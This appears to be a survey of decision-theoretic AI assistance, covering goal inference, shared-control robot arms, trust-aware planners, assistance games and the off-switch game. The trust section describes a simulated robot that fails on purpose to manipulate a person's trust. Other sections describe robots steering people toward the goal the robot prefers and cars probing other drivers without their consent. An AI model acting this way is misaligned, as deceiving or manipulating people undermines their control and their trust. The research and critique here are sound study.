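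The assistant cut the number of actions by 55 per cent with rollouts, and by 51 per cent with QMDP and a fixed human model. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25 per cent. An assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by only 78 per cent, because the player always opened the first door. The improvement over random help with rollouts was therefore a little over half of what perfect help would have achieved.

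Nobody played without the assistant, so the researchers compared the number of actions in each game with the minimum the player would have needed to reach the goal alone. This probably understates the benefit, since real players take detours.

In the kitchen game, players cooked one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, and mix or heat them, and could take several actions before handing the turn back. It could not pour anything into the bowl, because nobody could undo that. If it fetched the wrong ingredient, the player had to put it back, so this game had a penalty for unwanted help.

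Rollouts saved 64 per cent of the player's actions in the kitchen, and QMDP saved 54 per cent. The rollout assistant helped more readily, while the QMDP assistant waited until one dish was much more likely than the others. This is the same difference as in the soup-or-salad calculation, but here helping more readily worked better, probably because a wrong ingredient was a small nuisance. If the wrong help had been twice as bad as the right help was good, as it is for the cook, waiting might have worked better.

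In an earlier kitchen test with seven recipes, the assistant had saved only about 40 per cent with either method. Fern and colleagues attributed this to the recipes, most of which used the same ingredients. A player who fetched one of these ingredients gave the assistant little evidence about the dish, and the assistant often did nothing.

To find out whether a deeper search would help, the researchers replaced the students with simulated players based on the students' recorded actions.

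| | Doorman: actions saved | Doorman: seconds per decision | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 54.3% | 0.03 | 63.8% | 0.01 |
| Shallower search | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.19 |
| Deeper search | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 1.00 |

Both searches in the table sampled two responses for each action. In the doorman game, the deeper search saved eight more percentage points but took more than 80 times as long. In the kitchen, searching deeper made no significant difference. The test favoured the search, because the planner drew its samples from the same policies that controlled the simulated players. Its predictions would have been less accurate with real people.

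These results support using shortcuts in games where the player is always doing something informative. Neither game allowed questions, so the results provide little evidence about how well the shortcuts work when questions are possible.

### Predicting folders

The third test used records from real computer work. A program called the folder predictor suggested three folders whenever someone opened or saved a file. It took the person directly to its first suggestion, so a correct first guess needed no clicks and a correct second or third guess needed one. The original program made its three suggestions once and considered only folders the person had used before and the folders that contained them.

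Fern and colleagues changed both things. Their assistant made new suggestions after every click, since a person who ignores three suggestions and opens another folder has given away something about where they are going. It also gave some probability to all 226 folders:

P(f) = μ P₀(f) + (1 − μ)/226

P₀ is the original program's prediction for folder f, and μ is the proportion of past visits that were to folders the person had already used. Early in a task, when people often go to new folders, μ is low and the assistant spreads its probability over many folders. Later, μ approaches 1 and the assistant relies almost entirely on P₀.

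The researchers replayed 810 requests to open or save a file. A simulated user accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened the route and otherwise took the best route on its own. The table gives the average number of clicks.

| | Suggestions made once | New suggestions after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Folders used before | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Together, the two changes saved 0.14 clicks per request, or 10 per cent, more than the sum of their separate effects. The original predictor had already provided most of the benefit, reducing the clicks needed from 2.6 with the standard Windows suggestion to 1.37. The new assistant was mainly useful for avoiding long searches. In a 2007 workshop paper, Fern and colleagues report that requests no longer took more than six clicks, but that the first suggestion was right less often than the original predictor's because the assistant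 had to consider many more folders.

These results all depend on a simulated user that noticed every useful suggestion and spent no time reading the useless ones. A real person would have to look at three new suggestions after each click, and might find that more tiresome than an occasional extra click.

### Unlisted goals, changes of mind and people who adapt

The same workshop paper lists the model's limitations, and much of the later research starts from them. The first is that the list of goals is fixed. Bayes' rule can never give any probability to a goal that isn't on the list, so an assistant that knows only soup and salad will interpret someone making an omelette as making one or the other, and may even become very confident about it. The folder predictor avoided this problem by including every folder, but nobody can list every dish. The researchers could not yet say how an assistant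 should learn new goals, since it never sees goals directly, as it does states and actions.

The model also assumes the goal stays fixed within an episode. If a cook has taken three actions that suggest soup and then decides on salad, the odds on soup are 64 to 1, and it takes three actions that suggest salad to bring them back to even. In the meantime, the assistant will keep bringing stock. *NOPA* (2023), a planner for household help, lets the goal change and penalizes every action the assistant takes.

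Another problem arises when the person can't see everything. Someone who doesn't know where the flour is will open one cupboard after another. This doesn't match the best plan for any dish, so an assistant that expects competent behaviour will have trouble interpreting it. If the assistant recognized that the person was searching, it could point to the right cupboard. *NOPA* assumes that both the person and the assistant can see the whole state, and notes that this assumption is common in earlier work.

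The hardest assumption to drop is that the person ignores what the assistant might do next. In a hidden-goal MDP, the person can respond to a door the assistant has opened, but not to what they expect the assistant to do. Fern and Tadepalli thought this might be unrealistic. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (2026), Gori, Nioche and colleagues argue that a model with one decision-maker leaves an assistant unable to adapt to people who act strategically. They prefer a model with two, but acknowledge that it is intractable in general, so designers have to bring back some restrictions before they can use it.

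Once the person plans around the assistant, the same action can mean something different. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, in which the change in the assistant's belief depends on the person's whole policy as well as the observed action. If the cook gets a pot out early to signal for stock, and is also careful never to touch the pots on salad days, the probability of a pot given salad falls from 0.2 to perhaps 0.01. Seeing a pot should then raise the belief in soup from 0.5 to 0.99, which is enough for even the QMDP assistant to fetch the stock at once. An assistant that still uses the old human model raises its belief only to 0.8 and waits.

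## From 2012: robots that help before they know the goal

An assistant that opens doors or fetches ingredients can wait between actions for more evidence about the person's goal, but a robot arm that someone is steering with a joystick has to respond to every movement of the stick, even when it can't tell where the person is heading. Roboticists call this shared control or shared autonomy. Steering a robot arm without help is tedious because a joystick usually moves in fewer directions than the arm does, so shared control could make people with disabilities of the arm or hand more independent.

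### Blending the person's command with a prediction

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier methods fit one formula. If U is the position the person's command would take the arm to next, and P is the position the robot predicts they want, the arm moves to

(1 − α)U + αP

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the prediction counts. A system that pushes the arm away from obstacles keeps α constant. One that takes over for the final grasp switches α from 0 to 1.

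To get P, the robot first picks the most likely goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's method compares detours, which is better than picking the object nearest the hand because it accounts for where the hand came from. A goal's detour is the length of the path so far plus the shortest distance from the hand's current position to the goal, minus the shortest distance from the start to the goal. If paths are scored only by length, each goal's probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−detour).

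Suppose the hand has travelled 6 units. The nearer object is now 5 units away and was 8 units away at the start, so its detour is 3 units. The farther object is now 7 units away and was 12 units away at the start, so its detour is 1 unit. With equal priors, the odds on the farther object are e² to 1, a probability of 0.88, even though the hand is closer to the nearer one.

The robot then sets α according to its confidence in the predicted goal, which Dragan and Srinivasa based on the remaining distance to that goal. They compared a timid version, in which α rose with confidence but never reached 1, with an aggressive version that took over once confidence passed a threshold. Eight students controlled a robot's arm by moving their own arms in front of a tracking camera. The researchers made some predictions right by telling the robot which object the student had to grasp, and others wrong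 by having it assume the goal was the nearest object.

A wrong prediction added 30 seconds to tasks that took 28 seconds on average. The aggressive version was 19 seconds slower overall, but only because the robot was wrong in half the tasks. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, the aggressive version was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that it would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16 per cent of the time. By the threshold rule of the 1990s, a wrong takeover therefore loses about five times as much time as a right one saves.

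Students mostly preferred whichever version was faster. They disagreed on easy tasks where the robot predicted correctly, with some choosing the slower, timid version because they felt more in control. In the abstract of their journal article *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the person, and who the person is.

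### Helping with several goals at once

Blending gives little help until one goal stands out, which on a crowded table may not happen until the hand has almost arrived. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, dropped the step of choosing a goal. Their robot picks the motion a with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

Q(a) = Σ b(g) Q(x, a, u, g)

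Here b(g) is the belief in goal g, x is the arm's position and u is the person's command. Q(x, a, u, g) is the cost of making motion a, then finishing at the lowest possible cost, if the goal is g. This is the QMDP shortcut, with costs in place of rewards.

The robot's objective includes a penalty on the squared difference between its motion and the person's command, which keeps the two close. To a first approximation, the arm follows the command plus a push towards every goal, with each push weighted by the estimated probability that the person wants that goal.

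In one example, two cups are 30 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right. The robot assigns each cup a probability of one half, and its push towards a known goal would have a strength of 1. When the two pushes are weighted by these probabilities, their sideways parts cancel and their forward parts add up to 0.95, so the arm gets almost as much help as it would if the goal were known. A blending robot that measures confidence by the gap between the two probabilities would give no help.

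If the cups are directly to the left and right of the hand, the two pushes cancel and the arm just follows the joystick. Once the belief in the left cup reaches 0.8, the net push is 0.6 to the left. The designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for how help should grow with confidence.

The robot must update its belief about the person's goal from the person's commands alone. If it also counted the arm's motion, which it partly controls, it would grow more confident in whatever goal it already thought likely. The experts in the Lumière study made this mistake when they took the effects of their own advice as evidence about the person's goal.

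QMDP never asks questions or acts in order to learn. That was a weakness when the cook stood still, but a person steering a robot arm constantly provides evidence about their goal. Javdani and colleagues see the lack of such actions as an advantage, since the robot will never push against the person to find something out.

### Faster, but not better liked

Javdani and colleagues had ten people with experience in robotics pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, using both blending and the new method. The participants were faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

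The participants knew the new method saved them time, but they did not clearly prefer it. On a scale where 1 meant blending, 7 meant the new method and 4 meant no preference, the average answer was 2.9. They rated their willingness to use each system at 4.9 out of 7 for blending and 4.1 for the new method. With only ten people, neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people preferred blending, the slower system. One participant complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own.

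Some participants who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and only corrected it. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot when using the new method, though one of them still finished sooner with it than with blending. The model had assumed that people would steer as if no robot were helping.

The comparison was also somewhat biased against blending. The blending method based its confidence on distance, so it gave no help at the starting position, while the new method helped immediately. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from helping earlier, which a blending robot could also do with a different measure of confidence.

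A designer who wants people to feel more in control can raise the robot's penalty for departing from their commands, though grasps will be slower. The right penalty probably differs between someone who occasionally corrects the robot and someone who fights it. Javdani and colleagues suggest learning the cost function separately for each person.

### Leading someone to a different goal

Both of these methods assume that the person has chosen the right object. But the person may steer the arm towards a bottle too heavy for it, or choose a grasp that will slip. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) let the robot head for a better goal and see whether the person goes along with it.

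Their planner has two hidden variables. One is the person's current goal, which can change. The other is adaptability, written here as w, which is the probability that someone who sees the robot pursuing a different goal will switch to it. The person has to infer the robot's goal from its movements, and the model assumes that they remember only the last k of them. At each step, the probability that they switch to the robot's goal g is

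w · P(robot seems to be heading for g | its last k moves)

The robot updates its belief about both variables from the joystick input. It also receives a penalty at each step for seeming to pursue a different goal from the person's. Without this penalty, the planner would always go for the goal it rates highest, because only the robot's actions move the arm. A person and a robot carrying a table together don't need the penalty, because the table won't move if they pull in opposite directions.

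In an invented example, the right-hand bottle is worth 10 and the heavier left-hand one is worth 2. The person steers left. The robot thinks w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0, where 0 means the person will never switch. Each step of disagreement reduces the reward by 1. If the robot insists on the right-hand bottle for one step, the person switches with probability 0.25, which would gain 8, so insisting is worth 0.25 × 8 − 1 = 1. If the person keeps steering left, the probability that w is 0.5 falls to one third, and insisting again is worth 0.33. After a second refusal, that probability falls to 0.2, and a third attempt would be worth −0.2. The robot therefore insists twice and then gives in.

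In the experiment, 51 people cleared a table with a robot arm. The human-robot teams did significantly better with this planner than when the robot always followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot stayed high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) attributes the improvement to many of the participants adapting to the robot. An earlier paper, *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016), found that people rated such a robot as more trustworthy than one that pursued the best strategy without considering their adaptability, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).

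These results depend on the robot being right about which goal is better. A designer may know that a bottle is heavy without knowing that it contains the person's medicine. The robot would then lead adaptable people away from what they need, and only stubborn people would get the right bottle. A high trust rating would not reveal the problem, because people can trust a robot that has steered them away from a good choice.

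### Trust as the hidden state

People also stop robots from doing tasks the robots can do well. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied this with a robot that cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves. The team scored 1 point when the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it broke the glass, and scored nothing when the person moved the object.

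The hidden state is the person's trust in the robot, from 1 to 7. After each object, it changes according to

next trust = A · (current trust) + B + noise

where A and B depend on which object it was and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in. Chen and colleagues estimated these numbers from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after every object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it had further to fall when it was high. It stayed level or dropped slightly when the person stepped in.

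Trust affects behaviour through the person's estimate, q, of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object. The probability that they leave the robot alone is

1 / (1 + exp(−[q · r(success) + (1 − q) · r(failure)]))

where r is the team's score. This is the Boltzmann model for two actions, since stepping in is worth 0. Suppose that q is the same for all the objects, which the fitted model does not require. The formula then gives these probabilities of leaving the robot alone:

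| Person's estimate that the robot will succeed | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

A robot that never drops anything earns an average of 0.4 points by reaching for the glass when its estimate is 0.6. If it first raises the estimate to 0.9 by moving the bottles, reaching for the glass earns an average of 2.6 points.

The trust planner moved the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a planner that treated people's behaviour as fixed, which began with the glass. Among 201 people online, interventions were 54 per cent lower for the can and 31 per cent lower for the glass with the trust planner than with the other planner. Among 20 people with a real robot, nobody stopped the trust planner from taking the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71 per cent. The robot always succeeded in both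 experiments.

Moving safe objects first clearly helped, but there is weaker evidence that tracking each person's trust did. The experiments did not include a robot with a fixed rule to take the bottles first, which might have done as well. The statistical evidence for trust as the cause is also weak. A model of people's choices that included trust fitted the data slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it had at least three more parameters.

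*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the idea to a person who supervises a robot and can take over. Its planner updates a belief about the person's trust based on the incidents the robot encounters, how it handles them and whether the person takes over.

### A robot that fails on purpose

People can also trust a robot too much. Chen and colleagues computed what the planner would do if the robot had a 90 per cent chance of breaking the glass. They let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

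The robot first reached for the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person stepped in, trust was already low, so the robot went on to the glass, expecting them to step in again. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would stop it from taking the glass.

Letting the robot try the glass has an expected score of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if the person steps in. Failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it raises the expected score if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. In 10,000 simulated runs, the policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that tried to keep trust as high as possible.

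Nobody tested this on real people, and it might not work for long. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Once someone learns that the robot drops bottles on purpose, a dropped bottle is no longer evidence of clumsiness. The planner used this strategy because the arm could not speak. A robot that could speak could warn people that it would probably break the glass, instead of dropping a bottle.

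### Testing people without asking them

Reaching for the can was partly a test of the person. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues designed a planner for self-driving cars to run such tests. The hidden state is the other driver's style, such as attentive or distracted. At a junction, the car can edge forward and see whether the other driver yields. In simulation and in a user study, cars that tested other drivers estimated their styles better than cars that only watched.

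The planner adds a bonus for information to the usual reward for driving well:

expected reward + λ · (H(b) − E[H(b′)])

H is the entropy of the belief, b is the current belief, b′ is the belief after the driver responds, and λ sets how much the car will give up to learn more. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, so the entropy is 1 bit. When the car edges forward, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The car's belief that the driver is attentive rises to 0.82 if they brake and falls to 0.11 if they don't. The expected entropy afterwards is 0.60 bits, so edging forward reduces it by 0.40 bits on average. If both kinds of driver would behave alike while the car stays put, the car learns nothing about which kind it faces by watching.

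A bonus for reducing entropy can reward information that has no value for the decision. Watching the cook's first action would have lowered the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, but this had no value because asking would still have been the best choice. Similarly, a car with a large λ might test a driver even if it would wait whatever the result. The bonus is a substitute for planning far ahead, so a POMDP planner that looks far enough ahead doesn't need it.

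There is also an objection to testing people at all. The other driver hasn't agreed to take part and, unlike someone asked a question, can't decline. They can't tell whether the car is really pulling out or only testing their reaction. The risk falls mainly on distracted drivers, whom the test is meant to find and who are least able to respond safely.

Human drivers edge forward too, and a car that never did so could wait a long time at a busy junction. The usual planner can account for some of the harm this causes if its reward includes penalties for frightening the other driver and risking a crash. The car would then edge forward less, or from farther away. If the designer leaves these penalties out, the car will provoke reactions to gain information without regard to the fright or danger it causes. At home, where the assistant can speak, provoking people to learn something is harder to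 justify when a short question would settle it.

### When speaking has a price

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) extends the adaptability planner to robots that can talk. It adds speech to the POMDP as another action, with its own penalty in the reward function and its own effect on the person. A robot trying to carry the table differently can then say so instead of having to show it by pulling against the person.

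CommPlan, which Vaibhav Unhelkar, Shen Li and Julie Shah published in 2020, decides whether a robot should speak, when, and what it should say while sharing a workspace with a person. The designers learned part of its model from data and specified the rest by hand, since recordings of people talking with robots are hard to collect. During the task, a POMDP planner compares each possible message with staying silent. In experiments with people, CommPlan communicated effectively and improved the collaboration.

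This example uses invented numbers to show how such a planner chooses. A robot and a person each need one of two trays, and the robot estimates a 0.7 probability that the person will reach for the left one. If both reach for the same tray, the delay carries a penalty of 10.

- Reaching for the right tray without a word has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3.
- Waiting to see which tray the person takes costs 2.
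- Asking which tray they want costs 1.5, mostly for the time they take to answer.
- Announcing "I'll take the right one" costs 0.5. If nine in ten people who were about to take that tray then change their minds, a clash adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3, for a total of 0.8.

The robot should make the announcement. If the person is concentrating and the penalty for speech is four times as high, the announcement has a penalty of 2.3 and the question 6, so the robot should wait. The announcement is better than the question here because it needs no reply, but it leaves the person less choice. If they cared which tray they got, the penalty would have to include that too.

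### Learning when to call for help

A robot may also need help from the person. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) described a system for a mobile robot that explores unfamiliar places and sometimes gets stuck. A remote human operator supervises the robot and can guide it by placing a waypoint on a map. At each moment the robot either carries on or alerts the operator.

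Jiang and colleagues treat this as a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether their help would be useful now. A neural network summarizes the recent past, including the robot's speed, the area explored and the time since the last alert, instead of calculating a belief by Bayes' rule. It learns to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much an intervention would help. It also learns the long-term value of alerting the operator and of carrying on, using records of 134 simulated missions.

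The robot receives a reward of 1 for a step that explores new ground and −1 for one that doesn't. An alert that leads to a useful intervention earns between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much new area the robot then explores. An alert loses 1 point if it leads to a useless intervention, or if nobody answers and the robot makes progress anyway. The reward has no term for how busy the operator is, so it might encourage the robot to send alerts constantly.

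The learned policy sent alerts less often than a simple rule did. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it sent them based on fixed thresholds, for example when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third it used the learned policy. In all three sessions, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

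| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Participants reported the heaviest workload when the robot never interrupted them. Without alerts, they had to keep watching the robot while they checked the photographs. An assistant that reliably alerts people when it needs them lets them stop watching it, and a penalty for interrupting that covers only the moment of the interruption leaves out this benefit.

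As with the robot arm, better performance did not make people like the system more. Trust did not differ significantly between the sessions, and participants rated the learned and fixed alerts about equally useful (5.29 and 5.21). Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule was easier to understand because it reacted to things people could see, such as the robot stopping.

The simulations give some indication of whether the robot needed to plan ahead, which the outdoor trial did not test. With simulated expert operators, the robot explored 199 square metres using the fixed thresholds and 232 using the full system. A version that put one threshold on each of the two predictions reached 219, about three fifths of the full system's improvement. A method that learned from the same records but considered only the immediate reward reached 224. The long-term planner without the two predictions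 reached 220, and with simulated novices it explored less than either of these simpler methods.

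## From 2016: assistance as a game between two planners

Most earlier planners do not account for a cook who takes a pot out early to signal that stock is needed. Researchers call the cook's behaviour pedagogic when the cook acts partly to inform the assistant, and the assistant's behaviour pragmatic when it interprets the cook's actions with that in mind.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled the person and the assistant as two planners in one game, now usually called an assistance game. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from their behaviour, assuming they act efficiently. They saw two problems with it. The first is that an assistant that sees people reach for coffee every morning could learn to want coffee itself, when it should bring them coffee. The second is that someone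 who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the assistant where the spare coffee is.

### The assistance game

The game starts with a random draw of the state and the goal. Both players know the probabilities of this draw, but only the person sees the goal, which can be anything that determines the reward. At each step, both players see the state and choose an action, and both receive the same reward,

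R(s, b, a; g)

where s is the state, b the person's action, a the assistant's action and g the goal. They also see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward.

Because the reward is shared, the person gains from whatever the assistant learns, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for teaching or asking. But in a hidden-goal MDP, the person is part of the environment and has no reason to teach.

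### Paperclips and staples

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items while an assistant watches, and then the assistant makes many more. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth v and a staple is worth 1 − v, where v is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

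Suppose v is 0.49. Someone who acts efficiently makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The assistant learns only that v is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had given up 0.02 by making one of each, the assistant would have concluded that the two were about equally valuable and made 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

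With the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever this leads to a higher total. The total is 1 + 50 = 51 if the person makes one of each and 92 times the value of the better item otherwise, so the person makes one of each when v is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Teaching raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to 69.27, because it changes what about one person in nine does.

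Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid with 500 different sets of rewards. A demonstrator acting efficiently went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while one trying to teach also visited other rewarding places. The assistant learned more from the teaching demonstrations, even though it assumed that the demonstrator was acting efficiently. It did best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly efficient but not perfect, because many different goals have the same perfect route.

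### Turning two planners into one

Games in which two cooperating players have different information are extremely hard to solve in general. The simplest workaround is to fix the person's policy. The person then becomes part of the environment again, and the problem becomes what Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP. Solving it gives the best response to that policy, but can't show whether the person would do better by acting differently. In the office example, fixing the efficient policy would leave the assistant making 90 staples.

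Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a POMDP can also represent the joint problem. They imagine a coordinator who doesn't know the goal and who, at each step, gives the assistant an action and the person a rule, such as "take tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The hidden part of the state is still only the goal, so the assistant needs to remember only its belief. But the number of possible rules is the number of the person's actions raised to the power of the number of goals. With three actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. If the assistant also has three actions, the coordinator must consider 2,187 combinations at every step.

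Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the rules from the search. A planner that works backwards from the end of the game already has the assistant's response to each thing the person might do next. Since the person knows the goal, the planner can work out their best action directly and discard the others. If the assistant's plan π starts with action a and continues with plan π(b) after the person takes action b, its value is

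V(π, s, g) = R(s, g) + γ max over b of Σ T(s, b, a, s′) V(π(b), s′, g)

where the sum runs over all next states. The planner now compares three actions instead of 2,187, and Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal. They timed both methods on a cooking game with two ingredients:

| Recipes | Combinations per step, before | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
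| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster than the old one. With a third ingredient, the old method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The planner can also allow for human mistakes by replacing the maximum with an average weighted by Boltzmann probabilities.

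A person may not follow their half of the best pair of policies, even once it has been computed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction treats both players as if a designer could program them. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study players who learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly, though this still requires the person to follow a learning algorithm. In the long run, their efficient algorithms guarantee close to 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

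### Do people teach?

In one of the cooking games, a sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and a soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The assistant prepares meat first. In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, a person who wants soup prepares a tomato at the same time, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Someone working alone would only lose time by waiting, but here the assistant can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup, because they would otherwise have prepared a tomato.

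In simulations with four recipes, teams made the right dish 94 per cent of the time when the person taught in this way, and 70 per cent when the person acted as if alone. When the person also made random mistakes, the figures were 91 and 41 per cent. An assistant that expected an efficient person working alone was right 76 per cent of the time overall, about the same as one that expected to be taught, so most of the benefit came from the person's teaching rather than the assistant's pragmatic interpretation.

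Malik and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 12 people. Success rates were similar with two to four recipes, but with five the assistant that expected teaching did significantly better. Ten of the 12 preferred it. But the researchers had told participants which assistant was the "student" and which the "observer", and this may have affected their preferences. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both. One said she had tried to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

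A person's ability to teach the assistant can matter more than their skill at the task. In a game from Chan and colleagues, the person learns by trial which options give the highest rewards, while the assistant sees the person's choices but not the rewards. People who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the assistant, because it may be able to infer less from their choices about what they have learned.

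### Settling the goal in one step

Even with the faster update, planning over beliefs takes too long for most real tasks. In July 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identified a class of games with a much cheaper exact solution. ("Corrigible" means that people can correct the assistant's course.) The method builds up the assistant's behaviour in four steps:

1. Model a person who works alone, using the Boltzmann formula.
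2. Model a naive assistant that interprets every action as coming from that person.
3. Model a teaching person, who predicts how the naive assistant will respond and chooses the action with the best joint result.
4. Have the real assistant interpret actions as coming from the teaching person, and respond as well as it can.

The values in steps 2 to 4 assume that the assistant will know the goal after this turn, as QMDP does.

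The paper's example is a block-building game. Two blocks already stand in a stack, and the person and the assistant each add one. One target shape, here called the low shape, needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

Suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 0.25 that the person wants the low shape. Someone working alone on the low shape always puts their block at the side, while someone working on the tall shape is equally likely to start with either block. When the naive assistant sees a block at the side, its belief in the low shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the low shape becomes impossible. So a person who wants the low shape cannot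 get it with either move. This happens whenever the initial belief is below one third.

The teaching person takes account of the naive assistant's occasional mistakes. With its β at 1, the naive assistant follows a side block with another side block 40 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. A person who wants the low shape can therefore expect 0.80 points from starting with a side block and −0.24 from starting with a top block. For the tall shape, the figures are 1.20 and 1.76. The person does better to start at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one. If the real assistant assumes that the person always takes the better action, it can infer the goal from a single block.

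These signals work only if the naive assistant is imagined to make mistakes. If it never did, it would complete the tall shape whatever the person did, so both actions would look equally good for either goal. The person must also be reliable. A side block raises the real assistant's belief in the low shape to only 0.40 when the person's β is 1, compared with 0.55 when β is 2 and 0.86 when β is 5.

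The solution is exact under two conditions. First, for each goal, the teaching person's best actions must not also be best for any other goal. Second, after the person signals the goal, the team must still be able to get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can get more reward than that, so the policies are optimal. The algorithm checks both conditions as it runs, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player.

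Many ordinary tasks don't meet these conditions. The person needs at least as many distinct actions as there are goals, so someone with only two ways to begin a meal can't show which of ten dishes is the goal. The office example doesn't meet the conditions either, because a person who signals that v is 0.49 gives up 0.02.

The experiments are calculations for the two-shape game over a range of initial beliefs and values of β. As β rises, the naive assistant's belief levels off at the limit derived above, while the pragmatic assistant's approaches certainty. Nobody tested the method on people, and it could do harm with someone who doesn't teach. When the initial belief in the low shape is 0.25, the naive assistant always builds the tall one and is right 75 per cent of the time. The pragmatic assistant builds the low shape correctly but gets the tall one wrong whenever the person happens to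 start at the side, so it is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* answers this kind of objection by arguing that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the person does, which gives them more control. That is an advantage if people can learn the signals, because the naive assistant won't build the low shape whatever the person does.

### Why uncertainty can make an assistant defer

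Assistance games are also the basis of an argument about safety: an assistant that isn't sure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the assistant can act at once without consulting the person, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

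Let U be the action's value to the person, which the person knows and the assistant does not, and let being off be worth 0. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, then waiting is better than the best alternative by

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The assistant then gets the benefit of good actions and avoids the harm of bad ones, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

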